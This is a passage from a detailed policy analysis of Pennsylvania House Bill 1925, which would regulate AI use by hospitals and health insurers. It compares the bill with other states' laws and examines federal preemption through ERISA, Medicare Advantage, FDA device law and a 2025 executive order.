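The last safeguard in the table works only if people can reject the software's advice. MeriTalk reported that Sen. Ed Markey told a US Senate hearing about nurses who could not override clinical software without permission. He introduced a Right to Override Act. Venkat's bill should rule out software that blocks a doctor's decision, but it is less clear whether a hospital could still require a nurse to get a supervisor's approval before overriding the software.

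The departments could add most of the missing safeguards by regulation. Planted errors would probably be the most useful, because they measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, while the other safeguards only make reviewers more likely to catch them.

### How patients react when they learn about AI

Patients seem to want to know when AI has written a message, but to be slightly less satisfied with it when told. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier et al., 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 people from a Duke University Health System patient panel. They read replies to patients' questions, some written by AI and some by humans, with varying statements about who wrote them. On a five-point scale, they were about 0.3 points more satisfied with the AI's replies. Telling them that AI was the author lowered satisfaction by about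 0.1 points compared with naming a human. More than 75% were satisfied whatever they were told about authorship.

For a hospital, that is a small drawback to being honest, and its small size weakens the argument that disclaimers will frighten patients away from useful tools. Other experiments have found broader effects. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. When the advertisement mentioned that the doctor used AI, even only for administrative work, people rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment.

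The same three researchers had earlier tested whether disclosure changes how people respond to medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 2,280 participants read identical advice with different labels. They considered it less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had helped write it, and were somewhat less willing to follow it. Advice labeled as coming from both AI and a doctor also did worse than advice labeled as coming from a doctor alone.

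Lower trust protects patients if the advice is bad but harms them if it is good. A label doesn't show whether the advice is good, and patients are poor judges of that themselves. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) tested 300 people. Participants mostly could not tell AI's answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the AI's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'.

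All four studies used online scenarios, so the participants were not deciding about their own care. The studies also put the label beside the message, advice or advertisement. A general notice on a hospital's website could be much easier to miss. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Most skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed terms requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. A health notice would interest people more than a privacy policy, but a hospital that wants patients to see it should not rely on a web page.

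### Does a notice give patients anything to do?

A notice protects a patient directly only if she can act on it. The bill gives her a way to do so in one case, when AI writes and sends a message without a human's approval. The message must include instructions for reaching a person, so she can call someone if she doubts it.

The bill would not give patients a right to opt out of AI in their treatment. There is a case for this omission. In the Swedish trial, a woman with cancer who refused AI would have been less likely to have it found at screening. Opting out is also impractical when a hospital uses AI infection alarms for a whole ward. A right to have a doctor explain the AI's role would be easier to provide and might be more useful.

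Patients can already appeal an insurance denial. But the insurer's notice would be general, and a patient who receives it in January may not connect it to a denial in June.

A sentence in the denial letter would be more useful, especially next to the instructions for appealing. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and 12% of patients appeal. If the sentence raised that to 15%, there would be 30 more appeals, and if 80% of those succeeded, 24 more patients would get coverage. These numbers are hypothetical, and the sentence could instead reduce appeals if patients assumed that a computer must be right. An insurer or the Insurance Department could test this by randomly choosing which patients get a letter with the sentence and which get one without it.

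Even a vague notice has some indirect value. Doctors who deal with an insurer would know to ask what its software had recommended, and journalists and regulators could see which organizations admit to using AI. Someone like Mark Warble, the Hummelstown retiree who suspects that AI changed his prescription, would benefit less. He might learn that his clinic uses AI somewhere, but not whether it affected his prescription.

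### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument for human review does not depend on accuracy. A licensed reviewer can explain a denial to the patient's doctor. Software can also produce an explanation, but only the reviewer has a license, so a licensing board can discipline her if she denies care carelessly. She may also notice that the insurer's policy is unreasonable for this patient, even though the software applied it correctly. Erin Gabriel, a spokesperson for the Pennsylvania Health Access Network, told Kramer that most people are more comfortable with human oversight.

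Acting on this argument would harm some patients if a doctor using AI were less accurate than AI alone. If AI alone misdiagnosed 10 of every 100 patients and a doctor using AI misdiagnosed 12, two more patients would be misdiagnosed so that all 100 had someone to hold responsible. Many patients would reasonably prefer AI alone in that case.

Another reply is that the reviewer may be blamed for a decision they had little control over. Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor with two minutes per file and an AI-written summary may be legally responsible for a decision that the insurer's software and case targets largely determined. Green (2022) examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. The presence of human reviewers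 can also make a bad tool look safe. Green would require agencies to show that a tool is appropriate, and that human oversight of it works, before they use it.

The bill avoids part of this problem, because hospitals, insurers and plans would owe the fines and have to attest that their AI follows the rules. But an organization being sued could still argue that its doctor is at fault because the doctor was free to reject the AI's advice. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a California bill, AB 2575, addresses whether a health worker's ability to override AI can end a defendant's liability, but Pennsylvania's committee text does not address this.

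The accountability argument is stronger for insurance denials than for diagnoses. A patient with a lung scan mainly wants the right answer, and so does her radiologist. But an insurer saves money when it refuses to pay, so the patient has good reason to want a named professional who must justify the refusal. Act 146 already gives her doctor a way to question a qualified reviewer after a denial, and that conversation is more useful if the reviewer has read the file.

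## How does the bill compare with laws in other states?

House Bill 1925's rules for insurers resemble laws that many states already have, but its rules for hospitals are unusually broad. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states that regulate AI in coverage decisions. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) explains that these laws generally bar AI from denying care without a qualified professional's review and set standards for any AI that assists the reviewer. Most state laws on AI in treatment cover one narrow subject, such as psychotherapy or automated messages. No public evidence yet shows that any of these laws has reduced wrongful denials or improved care.

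### Wording borrowed from California

Much of the Pennsylvania bill closely follows two California laws that took effect in January 2025. One is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which covers utilization review. Like the Pennsylvania bill's insurer chapter, it requires insurers' AI to consider the patient's history, the circumstances the doctor describes and the rest of the record. It also forbids software to rely "solely on a group dataset" and requires insurers to review its "performance, use, and outcomes." The two texts were even closer before the House committee changed "periodically" to "at least quarterly" in the Pennsylvania bill.

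The overlap would save insurers some work, because a company that had already tested its software against the California rules could reuse most of the results. It could also help Pennsylvania regulators interpret the bill's vaguer phrases. For example, they could consult a California decision on what "solely" excludes, though it would not bind them.

California's SB 1120 is stronger than the bill in two ways. It bars AI from decisions to "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity, while Pennsylvania's reviewer rules apply only to decisions to "deny, reduce or terminate" benefits. Software that repeatedly asks a doctor for more records is arguably delaying care, so California may require a human where Pennsylvania would not. A California insurer that denies a request must also give the doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. House Bill 1925 has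 no such rule, although it would be an easy way to make reviewers answerable for their decisions.

Pennsylvania's bill does more than California's SB 1120 to protect the reviewer's independence. SB 1120 doesn't forbid insurers from penalizing reviewers who reject the software's advice, and it doesn't require reviewers to document that they read the records.

The other model is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), which covers messages that generative AI writes about patients' health. Pennsylvania's bill requires the same disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, and has nearly the same exception for messages that a licensed human has checked. California requires the disclaimer at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the start and end of a phone call. Pennsylvania's bill requires only that it be "clear and conspicuous,"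 so a hospital could mention AI once, at the end of a long call, and argue that it had complied.

### Rules for coverage decisions

| Law | Whom it covers | Must a human decide on denials? | What members learn | What the state receives | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania HB 1925 (not enacted) | Insurers, and Medicaid and CHIP plans | Yes, after reviewing the records | Whether the insurer uses AI | A yearly attestation | Two departments, with fines up to $250,000 a year; attorney general |
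| California SB 1120 | Insurers and health plans, including dental and vision | Yes | The insurer's policies on AI, on request | Those policies | Two departments; a fine for each failure, and willful violations by health plans are crimes |
| Texas SB 815 | Companies that conduct utilization review | Yes | No general AI notice | Nothing regularly, but the state can audit at any time | Insurance department; ordinary insurance penalties |
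| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers | Yes | No general AI notice | Nothing about AI | Insurance department; ordinary insurance penalties |
| Maryland HB 820 | Insurers, drug benefit managers and review companies | Yes | No general AI notice | Quarterly reports on AI in denials | Insurance commissioner; ordinary insurance penalties |
| Utah SB 319 (from January 2027) | Insurers and others that use AI in utilization review | Yes | Whether the insurer uses AI | Notice that the insurer uses AI | Insurance department; ordinary insurance penalties |

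The rules marked "Yes" in the third column vary in strictness. Texas has the strictest wording, because its law bars an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly." That arguably prohibits software from recommending a denial that a physician then approves, since the software has made part of the decision. Pennsylvania's bill would clearly allow this. Newspapers often describe the Texas law more mildly. For example, a Stateline article that POZ republished grouped Texas with Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska as states that ban AI as the "sole decision-maker."

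Arizona takes a simpler approach. A health care provider must independently review a claim or request before the insurer denies it, and the insurer may not rely solely on "any other source," according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. That phrase covers AI, a paper checklist or a colleague's advice, so no one has to decide what counts as AI. Pennsylvania's reviewer rules have a similar advantage if courts read them literally. By contrast, Oklahoma lawmakers advanced a proposal that would have required human review but not necessarily independent judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

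Utah's disclosure rule is the closest to Pennsylvania's. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), it requires notice to the public, the insurance department, doctors in the insurer's network and every member.

The largest difference is in the information regulators receive. Pennsylvania's departments would automatically get only the attestation. California's regulators receive each insurer's written policies, and the state's managed care department must check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys and report its findings. Colorado will join Maryland in requiring reports on AI in utilization review from January 2027, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

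Maryland also requires insurers to review their tools at least quarterly but to revise them only "if necessary," a qualifier that Pennsylvania's bill lacks.

### Rules for treatment

| Law | Whom it covers | What patients learn | What humans must do | What the state receives | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania HB 1925 (not enacted) | Hospitals, clinics and most providers' offices | That AI informs treatment decisions or wrote a message | Keep control of clinical decisions | A yearly attestation | Department of Health, with fines up to $250,000 a year; attorney general |
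| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | That AI wrote a message about their health | Nothing, but a human's review removes the need for a disclaimer | Nothing | Facility regulators and medical boards; existing licensing penalties |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health care practitioners | That the practitioner uses AI in diagnosis | Review the records AI creates | Nothing | Attorney general and licensing agencies; $5,000 to $250,000 per violation |
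| California AB 1979 (from January 2027) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Nothing new | Keep their independent judgment | Nothing | Medical boards for physicians; licensing boards can seek court orders |

Texas also has a general AI law, in force since January 2026, that requires providers to tell patients about AI used in their treatment. They must do so by the day treatment begins, except in an emergency. This requirement is more definite than Pennsylvania's "related written communications" because patients learn about the AI while they can still ask their doctor about it.

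California's AB 1979 is much narrower than Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925. Hospitals must take "reasonable steps" to let clinicians use their own judgment, but they don't have to file anything. California's governor signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026, the day the Pennsylvania House passed House Bill 1925. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the board as neutral. The state's hospitals were neutral once legislators had amended the bill, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026).

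AB 1979 clearly covers software working alone, while Pennsylvania's bill leaves that question open. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, AB 1979 forbids hospitals and clinics to let AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a license. That could create doubts about useful software, such as the program for diabetic eye disease.

Another new California law, SB 503, requires AI developers to give hospitals a summary of the training data, an account of how they tested the tool, and any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of bias, starting in January 2027. Developers generally haven't been willing to provide this information, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Pennsylvania's House committee, by contrast, removed vendors' direct duties from its bill. Pennsylvania hospitals may still benefit from SB 503, because vendors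 that have already prepared these documents for California hospitals would find it hard to justify refusing to share them.

House Bill 1925 exempts scribe applications, which makes it more lenient on them than some states' laws. Manatt Health reports that Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. Maine requires therapists to get a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session.

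### One bill for hospitals and insurers

Most states regulate hospitals' and insurers' use of AI in separate laws. California has at least four such laws, and Texas regulates the use of AI in diagnosis and in utilization review separately. In Manatt Health's count for 2026, six states had passed a total of six laws on insurers' use of AI, and six states had passed a total of seven laws on the use of AI in care.

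All three chapters of Pennsylvania's bill use the same definition of AI and the same schedule of fines, which would help health systems that own both hospitals and an insurance company, such as UPMC and Geisinger.

The main drawback is political, because a legislator who wants a doctor to review insurance denials must also vote for quarterly reviews in dental offices. The insurer chapter has precedents in states as different as Alabama and California, while the hospital chapter has few. If supporters can't pass the whole bill in 2027, they could introduce the insurer and Medicaid chapters alone. Patients would then gain less protection in hospitals, where existing law has the larger gap.

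Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader still, covering important decisions in many fields, including health care and insurance. Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that no longer requires risk management programs or impact assessments and exempts most activities of organizations covered by HIPAA. Colorado also passed HB 1139 that year, which deals specifically with AI in health coverage. It applies to insurers, drug benefit managers, review companies and managed care organizations, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.

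### Evidence from states with laws in force

No state appears to have announced an enforcement action under the laws in these tables, published a compliance report about them or shown that the laws changed denial rates. KFF's May 2026 comparison of state laws mentions none of these. Much of a regulator's work with insurers is confidential, so the lack of public evidence doesn't mean that insurers are complying or that regulators are ignoring the laws.

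Most of the laws are also new. California's took effect in January 2025, Texas's in September 2025, Maryland's in October 2025 and Arizona's in July 2026. A wrongful denial can take months to reach an outside reviewer, and an investigation takes longer.

The nearest example is a federal case described by KFF. The US Department of Labor alleged that a large company processing claims for employers' health plans had automatically denied claims in bulk without judging whether each patient needed the care. The settlement created a fund for patients whose claims were improperly denied. The case relied on existing rules for employers' plans and didn't necessarily involve AI, so it is stronger evidence about the value of a determined regulator than about AI laws.

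Maryland's reports will probably provide the first useful numbers, but a fall in denials there would be hard to attribute to the state's law. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization, which could also reduce denials.

### Does a separate Pennsylvania law cost too much?

The Chamber of Business and Industry objected in Riggleman's June letter to an "industry-specific, state-specific artificial intelligence framework." Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, raised a similar concern, saying that with "50 different regulatory frameworks," technology companies may decide that smaller states are "not worth it" (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

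Suppose an insurer uses the same program to review requests for back MRIs in four states, and the program recommends denying a request in each state.

- **Pennsylvania (under the bill):** A provider must read the records, document the review and reach an independent judgment. The insurer tells all its members that it uses AI and attests to its compliance once a year.
- **California:** A physician or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the recommendation of the doctor who asked for the scan. The insurer must have filed its policies on AI with the state, and the denial must give the doctor a name and phone number.
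- **Texas:** The recommendation itself may be unlawful if it counts as "partly" making the denial. The insurer's safest course is to let the program approve requests and send the rest to a physician without comment.
- **Maryland:** The insurer must record that it used AI and include the denial in its next quarterly report.

The insurer could avoid much of this complexity by using the strictest process everywhere. The program would never recommend a denial, a physician would decide every case it didn't approve, and the insurer would log each use of AI. Only the notices and filings would then differ by state. Pennsylvania reviewers wouldn't see the denial recommendations that the bill allows, but experiments suggest that reviewers decide more independently without a recommendation.

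The Chamber's objection to a state-specific law is fairly weak when applied to insurers. They already file policies and reports separately in each state, because states regulate most of the insurance business. If the new paperwork cost an insurer with a million Pennsylvania members $20,000 a year, that would be two cents per member.

Small practices have a better complaint, which is the cost per patient of complying with the bill. If writing policies, reviewing software every quarter and filing a statement cost a dentist in Erie with 2,000 patients $2,000 a year, that would be $1 per patient, or 50 times the insurer's cost. Differing state laws wouldn't add to this if the dentist worked only in Pennsylvania. Letting small offices rely on a vendor's tests would reduce the cost.

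Differing laws could still affect that dentist indirectly, because a vendor might not adapt its product for a state with few customers. Pennsylvania has about 13 million people, so a vendor is less likely to abandon it than a small state like Wyoming, and few of the bill's requirements would force a vendor to change its product.

The objection to an industry-specific law is even weaker, because a law for every industry could require companies to manage risk but couldn't sensibly specify what a doctor must read before refusing to pay for a scan. Colorado's experience suggests that a general law can be harder to keep in force, and that legislators may still have to write a separate law for health insurance.

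### What states could learn from one another

In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis argued for letting states differ because one state can try a new policy without imposing it on the whole country, and other states can copy it if it works. The argument is attractive for medical AI because nobody knows the best rules. Anderson asked whether 95%, 80%, or 70% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said, "We don't know the answer."

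As an experiment, Utah lets a company called Doctronic use AI to help renew existing prescriptions. In the current phase, a licensed practitioner authorizes every request. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program pending further discussion, because it believes that renewals require a new clinical assessment, Tanner reported. Any risk from the program is confined to one state. If the board is wrong, patients in places with few doctors could get their medicine more easily, and other states would have a reason to follow.

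Texas created a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI under relaxed rules, but Manatt Health found no publicly reported use of it. Connecticut is planning its own sandbox and will study whether several states could recognize one another's approvals, which would reduce duplicate applications.

States learn little from having different rules unless they collect comparable data. Pennsylvania's attestation would produce no figures to compare with Maryland's. If both states asked insurers the same questions about denials involving AI, they could begin to see whether requiring independent judgment makes a difference.

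## Could federal law override the bill?

Existing federal law would keep House Bill 1925 from governing insurance denials for roughly two in five Pennsylvanians, mainly people in large employers' plans and in Medicare Advantage. Under a rule called preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Most of the rest of the bill looks safe for now, because President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot cancel a state statute and Congress has not passed a law that would.

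### Employer plans and ERISA

An employer can buy a policy from an insurer, which pays workers' medical claims, or it can "self-insure" and pay the claims itself. Many self-insured employers hire an insurance company to run the plan, so a worker's card may carry an insurer's logo in both cases.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, treats the two arrangements differently:

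1. It overrides state laws that "relate to" private employers' benefit plans.
2. It makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, so a state can still control the policies that employers buy.
3. It forbids states to treat a self-insured plan as an insurer, so the exception doesn't let them regulate that plan.

The US Supreme Court applied the third rule to a Pennsylvania law in 1990, in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday*. FMC's self-insured plan had paid some of the medical bills of an employee's daughter after a car accident, and the company wanted the money back from her settlement. The law prohibited that kind of reimbursement. The Court held that the state could enforce its law against insurers but not against FMC's plan.

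House Bill 1925's rules for insurers would probably qualify as insurance regulation. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that gave members of health maintenance organizations independent medical review of denials. The bill's rule about what a reviewer must read first is similar. The Court has also barred members of private employers' plans from using state law to sue for damages over a denial, but the bill gives patients no right to sue. An insurer might still object if the attorney general asked a court to order it to repay members of those plans.

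Because Pennsylvania can't compel self-insured plans to comply, the committee text of House Bill 1925 lets them opt in. Few employers have an obvious reason to accept more paperwork and possible fines. The clause also doesn't specify how a plan would join, whether it could leave, or whether the Insurance Department could fine it. An employer could protect workers more reliably by writing the human review rules into its own plan documents, since ERISA lets workers sue to enforce a plan's terms. Some workers might benefit even if their employer did nothing, because an insurance company that runs both self-insured and fully insured plans may prefer one review process for all of them.

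About four million Pennsylvanians are probably in self-insured plans, since employers cover about half of the state's 13 million people and KFF's 2024 national survey found that 63% of covered workers were in such plans. That estimate includes some state and local government workers, whose plans ERISA generally doesn't govern. Pennsylvania could regulate those plans, but the bill's insurer chapter doesn't appear to cover them, and its opt-in clause mentions only ERISA plans.

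### Medicare Advantage

Private companies sell Medicare Advantage plans, but the federal government pays the companies and sets the rules. Under a law Congress passed, the federal standards override all state laws on these plans except those on licensing and financial solvency. Roughly 1.5 million Pennsylvanians have this coverage.

In the committee text, "MA" stands for Medical Assistance, the state's name for Medicaid, not Medicare Advantage. The text excludes Medicare supplement policies but doesn't mention Medicare Advantage, so someone could argue that the insurer chapter covers Medicare Advantage plans. Federal law would almost certainly prevent the state from enforcing the chapter against them. The same federal law defeated most of the claims in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict software.

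Federal rules already give Medicare Advantage patients some of what the bill would require. Since January 2024, a plan has had to judge medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. In guidance issued that February, Medicare officials explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision but may not let a prediction from a large data set replace those facts. If software predicts a 17-day nursing home stay, for example, the plan can't stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must also review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

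The federal rules don't require plans to tell members about AI or expressly protect a reviewer who rejects its advice. In late 2024, the Biden administration proposed adding a rule on AI and equal access to care, but the Trump administration left it out of the final regulations in April 2025.

Medicaid is different because the state runs it. Federal law sets minimum standards, including review of denials by someone with appropriate expertise, and generally lets Pennsylvania set stricter ones.

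### AI tools that are medical devices

Much of the AI that reads scans counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. A 1976 law prevents states from adding their own requirements for a device's safety or effectiveness where specific federal requirements already apply. The effect depends largely on how the device reached the market:

- **Premarket approval:** The FDA examines the safety and effectiveness of the riskiest devices in detail. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks state requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them.
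- **Clearance:** The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court held in 1996 that this process generally doesn't block state requirements. Most AI devices have taken this route.
- **De novo classification:** The FDA uses this route for new types of device with low or moderate risk, including the program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor. It sets conditions for each type, and the law on how far they displace state rules is less settled.

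Federal law probably would not override most of the hospital chapter, even for a device with premarket approval. The chapter mainly regulates how a hospital uses a tool, such as whether it tells patients about the tool and leaves decisions to clinicians, and federal device law largely leaves the practice of medicine to the states.

Two clauses are more vulnerable to federal override. The ban on "foreseeable, material risks of harm" could amount to a state safety standard for a device whose risks the FDA has already accepted. The duty to review and revise AI every quarter could also put a hospital in conflict with federal law, because a significant change to the software may need new FDA authorization. That conflict disappears if "revise" can mean retraining staff or changing how doctors use the results.

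Federal requirements may grow. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that in August the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI, which proposed paying most attention to riskier tools, such as those that take clinical action. The discussion paper can't displace state law because it imposes no requirements, but binding federal rules for those tools might.

### Three neighbors, one denied scan

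Suppose three neighbors in Erie have the same back pain, and their doctors request the same MRI. One insurance company handles all three requests. Its software recommends denying each one, and the company follows the recommendation.

| Coverage | Would the bill govern the denial? | Review required before the denial | What the patient can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual policy | Yes | Under Act 146, usually by a physician. The bill would add independent judgment based on the patient's records. | Appeal to the insurer, then to the state's outside review |
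| Private employer's self-insured plan | No, unless the plan opts in | Federal rules don't specifically require a clinician at this stage | Appeal to the plan, which must consult a health professional on medical questions, then usually to an outside reviewer |
| Medicare Advantage | No | By a physician or another suitable professional, under federal rules | Appeal to the plan. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. |

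Only the first neighbor could complain to Pennsylvania's Insurance Department that the reviewer had broken House Bill 1925. The second would complain about the plan to the US Department of Labor, and the third to Medicare. The second neighbor has the weakest guarantee that a clinician looked at the request before the company refused it.

If all three eventually got the scan and AI helped a radiologist read it, the bill's hospital chapter would cover them all in the same way, because its duties don't depend on who pays.

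### What Trump's order can and can't do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days before the House committee's hearing on Venkat's bill. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a team to sue over state AI laws that impose more than a minimal burden, and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. It also put some federal funding for states at risk.

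The executive order can't cancel a Pennsylvania statute because the US Constitution gives only itself, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order mainly tells federal agencies what to do. An agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress authorized the agency to issue it. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument days after the signing, writing that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

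Federal agencies were slow to carry out the order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that only the Justice Department had met a March 11 deadline for several of the tasks, having set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9. The threat still had some effect. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported in March that Republican legislators in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House.

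On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement can show how an agency interprets a statute, but a court would still have to decide whether that interpretation is right.

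### Lawsuits over state AI laws

A lawsuit threatens a state law more than the order itself does, because a judge can block the law. No court appears to have accepted the administration's argument for preempting state AI laws, and the two best-known cases ended or stalled before a judge had to rule on it.

In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Legislators replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal government ended up facing a weaker law without winning a judgment, although Colorado legislators had already delayed the 2024 law for their own reasons.

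In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The company's claim was about free speech, so the ruling offers little guidance on preemption.

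If Pennsylvania enacted House Bill 1925, the Justice Department could try at least three arguments against it.

The first possible challenge is that the bill burdens interstate commerce. This looks weak, since the bill treats Pennsylvania and out-of-state companies alike. It is even weaker against the insurer chapter, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 lets states regulate the insurance business even when their rules affect other states.

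It would also be hard to argue that existing federal law preempts the whole bill. ERISA, Medicare law and device law block particular applications of it, but no federal statute generally governs how hospitals and insurers use AI. The McCarran-Ferguson Act also weighs against preemption, because it generally stops a federal statute from overriding a state insurance law unless the statute specifically concerns insurance.

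The free speech argument is probably the strongest of the three, because the bill requires hospitals and insurers to disclose their use of AI. But the Supreme Court has long allowed states to make businesses give customers factual, uncontroversial information about their services, unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. A notice that an insurer uses AI to review requests for coverage fits that description fairly well. Even if a court struck down the notice requirement, it might leave the human review requirement in place.

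### Broadband money

The order's main financial threat is to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Pennsylvania's full share of the program is about $1.16 billion, so less than that is at risk. Broadband Breakfast's account of the order's first year mentions no state that has lost money.

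Pennsylvania could lose federal broadband funding over House Bill 1925, but the law would remain in force. A hospital in Scranton would still have to disclose its use of AI, while a rural county might get less help with broadband. The threat of losing funding works by making legislators less willing to pass the bill.

Pennsylvania could also challenge a cutoff in court. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but it must state them clearly, and they must relate to the program's purpose. The state could argue that Congress never made broadband money depend on how insurers review MRI requests.

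### Where Congress stands

Congress has the power to override much of the bill, and members have repeatedly tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's main tax and spending bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered state laws on developing AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). House Bill 1925 instead concerns the use of AI.

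The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, keeps that distinction. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that the act would preserve state rules for "deployers," the organizations that use AI, as well as laws that apply to everyone. Hospitals and insurers are normally deployers, so the act would leave most of House Bill 1925 intact. A hospital system that builds its own diagnostic software could still argue that it is a developer.

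The Pennsylvania House committee made a conflict with federal law less likely when it removed the bill's direct duties on vendors. If supporters restored those duties in 2027, a federal law about developers would be more likely to override that part of the bill.

Trahan's revised version goes further in the states' favor. According to a summary she published on November 19, it calls for "floor preemption," under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws stand. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. Maryland's quarterly reports and Pennsylvania's proposed reviewer rules, for example, protect patients in different ways.

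As of early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democratic control of both chambers from January could produce a federal standard but won't end the differences among states. Trump could veto a bill he thought left too much to the states.

The committee text requires all three Pennsylvania departments to check their AI regulations against federal law every three years. If Congress changed the law between reviews, hospitals and insurers could invoke the new law in court without waiting for the next review.

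### The Pennsylvania House's reply

The week it passed House Bill 1925, the Pennsylvania House also adopted a resolution against the federal threats. The Chestnut Hill Local reported that all 103 Democrats and 28 Republicans supported the resolution. Venkat's bill had won 13 more Republican votes, so some members apparently wanted AI rules for health care without a public dispute with Trump.

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Resolution No. 425* (2026), which Venkat co-sponsored in March, urges Trump and the Justice Department to stop threatening to sue states or withhold broadband money over AI laws. It also urges Congress to reject any "blanket moratorium" on state regulation, and asks Pennsylvania's members of Congress to support a federal framework that respects state authority. The resolution has no legal force.

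Both Democrats and Republicans in Pennsylvania have opposed federal preemption. Attorney General Dave Sunday, a Republican, joined 36 other attorneys general in a letter to Congress against it, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Coalition Objecting to Federal Moratorium on State Regulation* (2025). Sunday's office would enforce part of House Bill 1925.

### One national standard or state authority?

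Trump argues for a single standard on the grounds that AI is too important to the economy and to competition with China for states to impose separate rules. Jonathan Greer, president of the Insurance Federation of Pennsylvania, made a more practical argument at the December 2025 hearing, comparing AI with electronic health records, for which states had differing requirements before a national law (NewtownPANow, 2025). Rep. Joe Ciresi, who chairs the committee that approved the bill, conceded that "50 different laws can be a problem in industry" (White, 2025).

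The comparison with health records is only partly convincing. A hospital in Pittsburgh must be able to read a record from Ohio, so the two states need compatible systems. But an insurer can review an MRI request under different rules in each state. Uniform rules would save the insurer some money, but the savings on paperwork are probably small per member.

Supporters of state authority argue that states can respond faster and that one set of rules may not suit every community. They also point out that the federal government has not set the national standard it wants states to wait for. "We can't sit back and let nothing happen," Ciresi said. The lack of a national standard is the strongest argument against a moratorium, which would remove state protections without necessarily replacing them.

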